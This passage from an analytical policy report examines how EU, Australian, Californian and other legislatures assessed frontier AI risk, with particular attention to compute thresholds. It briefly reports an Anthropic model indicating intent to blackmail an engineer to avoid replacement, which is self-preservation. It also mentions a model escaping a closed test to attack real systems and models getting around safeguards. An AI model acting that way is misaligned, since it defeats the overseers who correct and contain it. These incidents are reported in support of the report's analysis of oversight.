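The Parliament therefore supplied the principle of binding duties for models, while the tiers and the compute threshold came from the negotiations. The Parliament also won some concessions in the last ten days. The November definition of systemic risk covered national security, public policy and public health but not fundamental rights, which the agreed version included. The change from implementing to delegated acts also gave the Parliament a veto over those acts.

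Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. Kutterer reports that negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. The same chips would pass the lowest of these in just over four minutes and the highest in about nine and a half months. The negotiators disagreed by a factor of 100,000, so they cannot have been confident about where danger begins.

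Kutterer traces the idea of regulating by compute to AI governance research, particularly a July 2023 paper on managing the risks of frontier models. That paper offered 10^26 as an example of "one simple approach", and the November draft used the same number. The paper did not justify the agreed threshold of 10^25, and Kutterer could not tell how this lower figure related to dangerous capabilities. Because the agreed definition refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, she reads the threshold as a rough attempt to capture the frontier models of the time. Hacker (2023), a law professor, wrote the day after the deal that only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it.

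After the law's adoption, the European Commission said that its Joint Research Centre was still studying how to classify models with systemic risk. Article 51, which sets the threshold, allows for mistakes in classification. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

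The Act's definitions are a more serious problem than its numerical threshold. A systemic risk has to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, which are defined as those of the most advanced models. Kutterer examined OpenAI's list of GPT-4's risks and found that most, such as bias and disinformation, had already appeared in smaller models. The main new risk was GPT-4's ability to combine with other systems to get around safeguards. A strict reading of the Act could therefore exclude a risk already present in smaller models from the systemic category, however widespread it became. Kutterer also found no common method for deciding when a risk is systemic. Lawmakers had taken the term from rules for large online platforms, but those rules had produced little experience of measuring systemic risk.

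### Haste, lobbying and national champions

Critics say that lawmakers rushed these rules under pressure from companies or from people worried about extinction. That criticism fits the threshold, which changed by a factor of ten in ten days, better than it fits Article 28b. The committees added the article late, and Kutterer says that placing it among the rules for high-risk uses caused inconsistencies. But they had more than five months after ChatGPT's release to consider it, and she argues that the Parliament's slower pace helped it keep up with the technology.

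Kutterer thinks time pressure, the debate about existential risk and the example of the platform rules probably shaped the deal. An explanatory passage in the agreement mentions weapons development and self-replicating models, which safety campaigners had been warning about. But it is hard to separate campaigners from companies here, because employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped write the July 2023 paper. OpenAI had reason to welcome the committees' refusal to call its models high-risk, but the committees also imposed more duties on it than the governments had proposed.

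Other critics say that national governments weakened the rules to protect their own companies. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France was home to the AI developer Mistral, and Germany to Aleph Alpha. The three governments replied that the risks lay in how people applied AI and not in the technology itself. The Commission had started from the same view in 2021.

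The critics are right that the rules became narrower. The Parliament's text would have required every developer of a foundation model to look for risks and reduce them, but under the final text most only have to document their models, give information to the companies that build on them, and respect copyright. The rules for the most powerful models, however, are stricter than the three governments wanted. Developers of these models have binding duties to evaluate them, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Following a code of practice is only one way to show that they comply. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 also brought in more models. Hacker called the duties for the top tier "fairly comprehensive and good", although he wanted the threshold lower still.

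By 2026 the threshold was drawing the opposite complaint. Compute thresholds become outdated as developers get more capability from each operation, and large training runs had also become common. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 operations within months. Experts and some EU governments had asked the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

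The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that the Parliament approved in June 2026, mostly concerned matters other than general-purpose models. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned apps that create fake nude images. The European Commission's online edition of the Act marks the Omnibus's changes, and the heading of *Article 51* has no such mark. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on the original date.

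### What the Parliament learned from the AI Office

The Commission created an AI Office to supervise these models, and members of the Parliament began pressing it almost at once. In July 2024 Benifei and others asked the office to involve academics and civil society in drafting the code of practice, according to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024). Benifei and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, then became co-chairs of a working group on the Act. Bertuzzi's *European Parliament to remain 'alert' in AI Act’s early days* (2024) reported that when the group first met the AI Office that October, members asked who was taking part in the drafting and sought a chance to comment on the first draft.

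The group met regularly and reported back to committee at least nine times between January 2025 and February 2026. In January 2025, its criticisms included a lack of transparency and resources, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources*. A month later, Benifei told the internal market committee that he still had "serious concerns" about what the second draft of the code required companies to reveal about their training data. When the final code appeared in July 2025, he and McNamara called it a "compromise that retains core protections" despite intense lobbying, in a statement that MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025) summarized. The group supervised the drafting closely, but members learned little about the models from this work.

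After Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, answered a member's written question about whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She said that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She also said that access to models would become mandatory in August. Until then, the Commission depended on companies to provide it voluntarily. In May, OpenAI had offered access to its newest model, GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had not yet agreed to provide Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026).

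The internal market committee questioned Anthropic on July 14, 2026. It had asked for the company's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that this annoyed members. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, told Politico it was clear that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

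Members asked mostly about Europe's reliance on American AI and what Anthropic was doing to keep Europeans safe. A technical employee could have been a better witness if they had wanted to ask about test results. Greenberg described Project Glasswing, through which about 150 organizations were using Anthropic's technology to look for flaws in software. He said they had found more than 10,000 in the first month. A member could have asked how many of those flaws were serious and how many had been fixed, since finding a flaw does not make software safer unless it is fixed. Van Sparrentak's question about safety was broad and invited the reassurance she received.

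A week or so later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. If the notification came before the blog post, Benifei should have complained that the Commission did not tell the Parliament.

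The Commission used its new powers quickly. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Virkkunen said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the AI Office found the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. These requests are a stronger check than any parliamentary committee had managed, but the answers go to the Commission. In public, members of Parliament have received briefings, staff numbers and descriptions of the requests, but no model evaluation results.

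The Act may also not cover the behavior the Commission is investigating. It exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reported in September that it was unclear how the Act applies when a model escapes from a closed test and attacks real systems. The November 2023 compromise had contained a similar exclusion for work before release, which made sense if a model could do no harm before it went on sale. Lawmakers were now asking whether to extend the Act to models in testing. In an October interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Benifei also discussed reviving plans for EU rules on liability for harm caused by AI, an earlier version of which the Commission had withdrawn.

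## The Australian Senate inquiry into adopting AI, 2024

In November 2024, an Australian Senate committee proposed a new law on high-risk uses of AI that would list every general-purpose model as high-risk. Its reasons were mostly about how technology companies treat other people's data. The proposal was blunter than the European Union's approach, which gave general-purpose models their own rules and kept the strictest for the most powerful ones. The Australian government has since chosen to rely on existing laws.

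The Senate created the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on March 26, 2024, to study the opportunities and effects of AI's uptake in Australia. The terms of reference, reprinted in *Introduction and background*, the first chapter of the committee's final report, listed bias, discrimination and error, threats to democracy, and environmental damage. They did not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control, though "risks and harms" was broad enough to cover both. Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party chaired the committee, with David Shoebridge of the Greens as deputy. The other four members were a second Labor senator, two senators from the opposition Coalition, and an independent, David Pocock.

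The committee held six days of hearings between May and September. It made two reporting errors, neither of which affects its findings. It reported receiving 245 public submissions, but its appendix marks the last one as confidential, so the public total is 244. It also dated its interim report to October 2023, five months before the committee existed, instead of October 2024.

The appendix to the Australian Senate's full report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), names exactly 100 witnesses, who can be grouped by organization or role.

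| Witnesses | People |
|---|---|
| Companies and industry associations | 24 |
| Academics and research institutes | 23 |
| Government bodies | 22 |
| Unions and creators' groups | 16 |
| Legal and medical associations | 7 |
| Rights groups and a think tank | 6 |
| AI safety groups | 2 |

Counting individual witnesses gives more weight to organizations that sent several people, such as the Law Council, which sent five. If each organization or independent expert is counted once, the safety groups still had only two of the 55 places. Their witnesses were Greg Sadler, chief executive of the policy group Good Ancestors, and Soroush Pour, who ran the company Harmony Intelligence. Both appeared on August 16, the same day as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI sent a written submission but no witness, and Anthropic sent neither.

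### One page on catastrophe

Senators received warnings about the most serious risks. Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, the group's summary of its evidence, covers misuse and loss of control. The group asked for an Australian AI safety institute that would evaluate advanced systems, sponsor research and work with similar bodies abroad. It also wanted import rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA, to guard against engineered pathogens. Hunter Jay, a software engineer and co-founder of a fruit-harvesting robot company, told senators that people were understating how serious AI development is (*Dear Senators, AI is an existential risk*).

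Little of this reached the report. Its chapter on risk, *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, has four paragraphs on "frontier AI models and catastrophic risks". One defines frontier models, two quote or describe the declaration that Australia and 27 other countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the last lists what Australia promised by signing it. The committee cited Good Ancestors there for the content of the declaration, and elsewhere for a survey showing that the public wanted AI audits, but never for anything about what a model can do.

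The committee also defined frontier models poorly, as general-purpose systems "with capabilities that could severely threaten public safety and global security", such as designing chemical weapons or evading human control. A model without such capabilities is not a frontier model under this definition, so the definition cannot be used to ask whether the most advanced models are dangerous. Later in the chapter, the committee wrote that frontier models "may possess" these capabilities, which makes this an open question again. To describe artificial general intelligence, it relied on an Amazon web page and a comparison with *The Terminator*. The chapter's text uses the phrase "existential risks" once, in a quotation from the Law Council, which used it to mean concerns about what it is to be human.

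Some readers mistook a warning in the Bletchley declaration for the committee's own finding. *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety* (Muscat, 2024) reported the inquiry as saying that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". The committee had taken those words from the declaration through Good Ancestors' submission, and had neither tested them nor offered evidence of its own.

The report's contents page shows roughly how much space the evidence on each subject received, leaving out the committee's conclusions.

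| Subject | Pages of evidence | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI and catastrophic risk | 1 | 0 |
| Jobs, workplaces and training | 11 | 3 |
| Creative industries, mainly copyright | 14 | 3 |
| Automated decisions, including bias | 24 | 2 |
| Environment and data centers | 17 | 1 |

The other four of the 13 recommendations concern the proposed law and support for Australia's own AI industry. A committee on AI adoption had good reason to spend more time on automated decisions than on loss of control. Australians had recently lived through Robodebt, a government scheme that used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments many people did not owe. But one page was not enough to support any conclusion about how high catastrophic risk is.

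The report does not show any senator asking a witness to defend a probability of disaster or a claim about a dangerous capability. Good Ancestors and Harmony Intelligence sent five follow-up answers after their hearing, and the titles do not mention such a question either. They refer to workplace participation, deepfakes, the funding and structure of a safety institute, how to engage with government, and a comparison of Canadian and European law. If a senator did ask such a question aloud, the answer had no visible effect on the committee's findings.

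The committee checked one forecast against events by obtaining a two-month extension, to November 26, to see whether generative AI disrupted the US election. It found no significant effect on the campaign or the result, and noted that some of the most notable disinformation, such as hoax bomb threats, had not involved AI. Yet it still described the use of deepfakes and other AI tools against democracy as "perhaps one of the most significant risks", and reaffirmed its earlier recommendations on elections. A single election could not show that the danger was small, but the committee did not explain why this finding left its assessment unchanged.

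### From evasive answers to "high-risk"

Senators were much more persistent about training data. They gave Google a list of 28 of its products and services and asked which had supplied user data for training its AI. Google replied that it trained only on publicly available data and pointed to its privacy policy. Amazon confirmed that it had used a "limited number of voice recordings" from Alexa devices. Meta admitted using public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, but did not say whether it had used private messages from Messenger and WhatsApp.

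The senators asked specific questions, followed up in writing, and published the gaps in the answers. They also had an independent measure of developers' openness, a Stanford University index scored out of 100. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41. Senators could have pursued dangerous capabilities in the same way, by asking Google and Microsoft which tests they had run to see whether their models could help with weapons, what the results were, and who had checked them.

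These exchanges led directly to Recommendation 3, that the law's list of high-risk uses should explicitly include general-purpose models. The committee gave its reasons in one paragraph, citing the models' opacity, their developers' market power and dislike of regulation, the "theft" of copyrighted work, the collection of personal information without consent, the models' wide range of possible applications, and the companies' avoidance of the committee's questions. It did not cite weapons or loss of control.

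Most of those reasons support rules on transparency, privacy and copyright. They only weakly support calling every general-purpose model high-risk, because a company can be secretive about a harmless product. The breadth of applications is a better reason, but the committee left useful evidence for it out of its argument. Submissions to an earlier government consultation had warned that regulating by risk category might miss unpredictable dangers, particularly from frontier models.

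The recommendation also treats a model as if it were a use. The same language model can summarize a meeting or help decide who gets a loan, and only the second is an obvious candidate for special rules. Regulating the model itself, as the EU does, requires a way to separate powerful models from trivial ones, and the committee proposed none. It argued that firms rich enough to build these models could afford to comply, which is true of Google but much less true of a university training a small model. The committee also wanted more government support for "sovereign AI capability", but its recommendation risked putting the heaviest duties on the Australian developers it hoped to encourage.

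### The case for a dedicated law

The committee chose a single AI Act for the whole economy, an option the Australian Government had already proposed. Its proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (September 2024), set out ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, transparency and accountability. The paper's other options for imposing them were to amend existing laws one by one or to pass a framework law with linked amendments.

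The committee's main argument was that separate amendments would leave gaps and need constant revision. There was decent evidence for gaps, as the government's paper had found that many laws assume a human makes each decision, and that it was unclear who would be liable when an AI system made one. But a framework law might also have filled the gaps, and the committee acknowledged merit in that option.

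The committee also described the opposing evidence unfairly. It wrote that support for adapting existing laws came "particularly from the big tech companies". The chapter does quote an association of digital companies in support of that approach, but it also quotes the public broadcaster SBS, the Governance Institute of Australia, a financial industry group and the Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay. Finlay thought Australia should adapt existing laws where it could and add specific rules for any remaining gaps.

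Another of the committee's arguments was consistency with the "approaches or intended approaches" of the EU, Canada, Britain and the United States. None of these could show whether a general AI law worked. By the committee's account, the EU's Act had commenced only that August, Canada's bill had been before its parliament since 2022, Britain had only announced a bill, and the US had an executive order that relied mainly on guidelines.

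In their *Dissenting report*, the two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, supported an AI Act only as a last resort, for gaps that amendments could not fill. They said such an Act would "invariably" harm productivity but cited no study of a comparable law. On Recommendation 3, they argued that a well-drafted principle would catch any high-risk use, making a list redundant. That argument works for a loan decision but does not settle how a principle about uses would apply to a model with no fixed use. They also called the government's failure to act over the previous two years a disgrace, although they wanted little new law themselves. Their discussion of national security focused on foreign actors using stolen data, scams and phishing.

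Pocock, by contrast, asked for a guardrails law in the next sitting period and money for a national AI safety centre in the next budget (Pocock, in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*). He quoted Sadler's evidence that the government's existing AI centre had to promote adoption, a goal that competed with safety, and that Australia needed an institute "on the UK model" for frontier risks. Several other submitters had called for some kind of oversight body. The majority recorded these requests in its chapter on regulation but made no recommendation on them.

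### What the government did

Ministers took about sixteen months to respond to the committee. Meanwhile, on December 2, 2025, they published a National AI Plan focused on attracting investment, spreading AI's benefits and keeping Australians safe. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on April 1, grouping the recommendations under seven themes instead of accepting or rejecting each one. It said established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. In the response, the government did not announce an AI Act, mention the ten guardrails, or say whether general-purpose models are high-risk. The Labor government had in effect taken a position closer to the Coalition's dissent than to its own senator's report.

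The government created an AI Safety Institute with A$29.8 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. That is less than a tenth of the £50 million a year that the House of Lords committee recorded for the British institute. The Australian institute will monitor and test frontier models, advise ministers and regulators, and work with foreign institutes. Because it will have no regulatory powers, it will presumably depend on developers to give it access to models before release, and in September 2026 Anthropic showed that a developer can withhold that access.

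In the same response, ministers wrote that AI's largest effects on employment were at least a decade away. They cited an official study based on the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, three years before the government's response.

The committee deserves little credit for the direction of policy. The government had started consulting on AI regulation in June 2023, signed the Bletchley declaration that November, and by January 2024 was considering mandatory duties for high-risk AI. In its September paper, it had also asked how the rules should apply to general-purpose models. The committee contributed a choice among these options, which the government did not follow. The safety institute matches what Pocock and the safety groups had requested, but Australia had already promised at Bletchley to develop ways of evaluating frontier AI, so it is hard to say how much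 their evidence mattered.

The inquiry's most original work was its record of what Amazon, Google and Meta would not disclose, which was relevant mainly to copyright and privacy. On copyright, the government has ruled out an exception that would let developers mine copyrighted text and data freely. It is still consulting on licensing and enforcement through a group it set up in December 2023, before the inquiry began.

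Parliament is likely to reconsider whether to regulate AI through new laws or existing ones. In March 2025 its public accounts committee asked for a permanent joint committee on AI and emerging technologies (GovTech Review's *Audit Committee recommends whole-of-government framework for AI use*). The government has also backed a Coalition proposal for a joint select committee that would examine national security and the adequacy of existing laws, among other subjects (Liberal Party of Australia's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*).

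## California's frontier AI bills and the reports of state study committees

In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which requires the developers of the largest AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill also written by state senator Scott Wiener. Both bills set a threshold of 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's. By late 2026, some of the most capable models were below it.

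### Staff analyses and eight minutes of testimony

California's committees write down more of their reasoning than US Senate committees do. Before each hearing, staff publish an analysis that explains the bill, gives the arguments for and against it, and often proposes amendments. Witnesses then testify briefly, members ask questions, and the committee votes, usually on an amended text.

Committees may hear only a few minutes of testimony on a bill. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) records that at the last hearing on SB 53, on September 11, 2025, the chair allowed two witnesses a side and two minutes each, or eight minutes in total. Legislators had rewritten the bill the week before. The Senate's 37–0 vote is also weak evidence of scrutiny. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that senators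 voted in May, before Wiener added the publication requirements. The staff analyses are therefore the best place to see which claims anyone checked.

Mostly the same groups argued over both bills. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both, which in California means they promoted the bills from outside the legislature. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of trade associations against SB 1047. Its contact on the bill, Ronak Daylami, had been chief consultant of the Assembly privacy committee that would later amend it, according to CalChamber (2024). The Chamber of Progress, a separate industry group, opposed both bills. Anthropic supported SB 53.

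### Evidence that models could cause mass harm

The Chamber of Progress called the dangers behind SB 1047 "imagined threats of machines run amok". In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), staff replied that this contradicted public statements by industry leaders and prominent academics. They quoted the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had signed. The signatures show that serious people believe in the danger, but they aren't evidence of what a model can do.

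The bill's supporters provided the closest thing to a test result. Wiener told the committee that safety tests had found "warning signs" in existing models. The Center for AI Safety quoted METR, a nonprofit that tests models, as saying it was "no longer obvious" that systems more capable than GPT-4 would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm. Staff repeated both statements without asking what the tests had measured. In June 2024, Assembly staff asked whether GPT-4 itself could cause a disaster on the scale the bill described, and answered "Possible, but unlikely" without citing anything.

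A year later the evidence was more specific. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. This appears to be the work by Kevin Esvelt and colleagues that the House of Lords committee had cited. The analysis also described a 2022 experiment in which a modified drug-design system proposed 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours.

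Neither example fits SB 53 as well as it first seems to. A working group that Newsom set up after the veto advised legislators to ask how much danger models add to what people could already do, for instance with a search engine, but staff gave no result for students who had only a search engine. The chemical weapons experiment used a specialized drug-design system, and SB 53 covers only general-purpose models. The experiment better supports the warning in Newsom's veto message that small specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

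Staff corrected one overstatement about an experiment in which an Anthropic model learned that an engineer was about to replace it. In July they wrote that the model had "blackmailed the engineer", but in September they changed this to say it had "indicated an intent" to do so.

### Testing a model before it exists

SB 1047 relied on developers being able to find dangerous capabilities. The April 2024 version required a developer to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have one. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Senate staff found that the coalition had misread the bill. A developer that could not rule out danger could still train the model if it first put safeguards in place, and staff expected most developers to be in that position.

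Assembly staff were more sympathetic to the objection and agreed, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), that judging a model in advance was confusing. The committee removed the exemption for models that a developer had judged safe. This made the bill stricter than the version the coalition had attacked, because every developer of a covered model now had to assess it.

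Staff examined much less closely whether an assessment after training would find the danger. Senate staff relied on companies' voluntary promises to the White House and on Altman's testimony to the US Senate, where he said OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4. Amodei had told the same US senators that the science of testing was in its infancy. The bill counted a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as a critical harm if it did at least $500 million in damage. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk and supported the bill, pointed out that a preliminary test could hardly measure the damage, but the figure stayed in the bill.

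SB 53 avoids the difficulty by not prescribing any tests. It requires developers to publish whether and how they assess catastrophic risk. A developer with a poor method complies as long as it describes the method honestly and follows it.

### Open release and the fine-tuning line

Some developers release models openly by publishing the numerical weights, so that anyone can run and modify the models. The Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 1047 would discourage open release because developers would have to build in a "full shutdown" and might be liable for what strangers did with their models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection resolved the shutdown objection by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control.

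The original developer remained liable for a modified copy until somebody fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Staff compared that threshold with leaked specifications for GPT-4, which listed about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of training data. According to OpenAI, a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens.

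If operations rise in proportion to tokens, fine-tuning can start to change a model with about 0.0000015% of the computing used in its original training. The bill set its threshold at 30% of 10^26 operations, about 20 million times higher. Someone else could therefore change a model's behavior with very little computing, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result. Staff doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety against all fine-tuning below the threshold.

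This was the most careful technical check in the analyses of either bill, and its result supported the opponents. But the committee kept the number until at least 2027, when a proposed state body, the Frontier Model Division, could change it. Staff did not estimate how many developers would stop releasing models openly. That question became much less urgent with SB 53, which does not ban the release of dangerous models or require developers to be able to shut them down.

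### Why legislators counted operations

In the Senate analysis, Wiener explained that the average performance of AI models rises predictably with the computing power used to train them. The largest models of early 2024 had used about 10^25 operations. Since those models already showed warning signs, he thought it prudent to test any model trained with ten times as much computing power, or 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same threshold. Training on that scale cost more than $100 million, so Wiener could also promise startups that they would have no new duties.

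The Chamber of Commerce's coalition told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that a compute threshold would be obsolete "within a year". The original bill partly addressed this by also covering any model that could be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations. Staff asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. By June 2024 the clause was gone, and the Assembly privacy committee instead gave the Frontier Model Division power to change the number every year from 2027. The division could not change a second condition, that training must have cost more than $100 million, so the bill would still not have covered a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

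The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024). Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin'* (2024) dates the veto to September 29 and says Newsom was concerned about which models the bill covered. He wrote in his veto message that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". In June 2025, his working group advised against relying on any single threshold and wanted lawmakers to be able to change both the threshold's value and what it measured.

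SB 53 kept the training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Staff wrote in both 2025 analyses that progress in AI "owes mostly to 'scaling'", meaning training with more resources. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis for the September hearing, shows that other parts of the bill changed a great deal.

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
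|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in view | Mass casualties or $500 million | Over 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion |
| Models covered | Those above 10^26 operations and $100 million | All general-purpose models from a large developer that has trained one above 10^26 | Only those above 10^26 |
| Who can change the compute line | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General | Legislature |
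| Compulsory outside audits | From 2028 | From 2030 | None |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |

The threshold for catastrophic harm fell as the duties became lighter. A disaster that killed 51 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but only "moderate" on the House of Lords committee's scale. The final bill also capped penalties at $1 million, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to the fullest duties.

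### A sixfold gain every year

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published by Ho and colleagues in December 2025, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which makes compute thresholds go out of date. At that rate, if a capability needs 10^26 operations today, a developer could reach it with about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, far below California's threshold of 10^26.

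At this rate, the requirement falls from 10^26 to 10^25 in about 15 months. Almost 18 months passed between the first of these hearings on SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53, enough time for the requirement to fall to about 7 × 10^24. The coalition's warning about obsolescence was therefore sound, but the legislature reused the number anyway. The threshold would become outdated even if the estimate were badly wrong. If efficiency only tripled each year, the same capability would need just 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years.

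On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the staff's view that scaling explains most of it. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing went into Claude, so California cannot rely on them to identify which models exceed the threshold.

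SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained one or started to, and one with over $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer". If Kaplan counted operations as the law does, most of the 2026 Claude models are not frontier models. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report when it releases them, and the law would encourage but not require it to report safety incidents that involve them. Kaplan's "most" suggests that at least one model exceeded the threshold, in which case Anthropic is still a frontier developer and must still publish a safety framework, but the framework has to cover only the models above the threshold.

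The threshold is only part of the problem. Under the July text, if a large developer had done one training run above 10^26 operations, the bill would also have covered its other general-purpose models, unless the company explained why a particular model posed no material risk. The September amendments removed models below the threshold to address opponents' concerns. They also removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition, although staff acknowledged in the same analysis that more efficient training might reduce the computing needed for a catastrophe.

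By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change SB 53's definitions. It may propose criteria based on capabilities, but only the legislature can adopt its recommendations. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, a capability that needed 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would need about 1.8 × 10^24.

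### The case for keeping compute as a first filter

A compute threshold is still easier to apply than the capability threshold that Altman preferred, because a developer knows before training how much compute a run will use. It also spares universities and small companies that could never afford a run that large, whereas the Australian Senate committee proposed to call every general-purpose model high-risk. Companies that can train a model with 10^27 operations benefit from more efficient algorithms too, so the largest runs are still a sensible place to look for new dangers. Kaplan himself called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

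These are good reasons to use compute to decide which companies the state should watch, but much weaker reasons to use it to decide which of those companies' models are exempt. A company that has trained one enormous model can probably also build a smaller one that is just as capable. The July version of SB 53 came close to using compute only to select companies, but it would have missed any company that never crossed the compute threshold. Catching such a company would require a second test based on capabilities, which would raise a problem Senate staff had identified in 2024, how to choose the benchmarks.

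### What 18 state reports left out

Most other states have not yet debated thresholds. In *Regulating AI* (July 2026), Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues examined what state AI committees had written about the technology's benefits and risks. They searched Google for each of the 50 states, using up to 64 combinations of terms and checking the top ten results each time. They found committees in 31 states and published reports from 18.

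The team developed its codes from seven of the reports, and one author then applied them to all 18. A researcher matched every risk that a report mentioned, however briefly, to the 24 categories of the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue drawn from 65 documents. These appear to be the same 24 categories that experts rated in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. Those experts put weapons and cyberattacks near the top.

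Migineishvili and colleagues write that 13% of the 18 committee reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, against 57% of the research papers. The 13% must be a slip, because it doesn't match any whole number of reports. Their table gives 16%, which fits three reports. At the papers' rate, about ten would have mentioned these dangers. None of the reports mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's, a risk that 48% of the papers raised. But half the reports discussed systems that work worse for some groups of people, against 17% of the papers.

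The comparison makes the committees look more negligent than they were. The repository consists of documents written to classify AI's risks, so they cover more of them than a state report that may be only five pages long. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry. Several of the committees were also executive bodies with narrow assignments. Wisconsin's governor asked for workforce advice, and Oklahoma's task force wrote a strategy for using AI in state agencies. South Dakota's legislators were also studying children's access to the internet. Vermont's report dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

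No committee on the list has frontier AI in its title, so the low count is weak evidence that state officials considered catastrophic risk and dismissed it. California's legislators examined that risk more closely than those of any other state, but the study omits the committees that handled SB 1047 and SB 53. Its entry for California is a 2023 report on generative AI that Newsom had ordered.

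## Canada's parallel committee studies, 2025–26

A committee of Canada's House of Commons devoted whole sessions to catastrophic AI risk, which most American state committees left out of their reports. Between November 2025 and February 2026, seven witnesses told its members that the race to build superintelligence could end in human extinction. A British parliamentary committee on human rights heard similar warnings. At least seven other committees of Canada's Parliament studied AI between late 2025 and the end of 2026.

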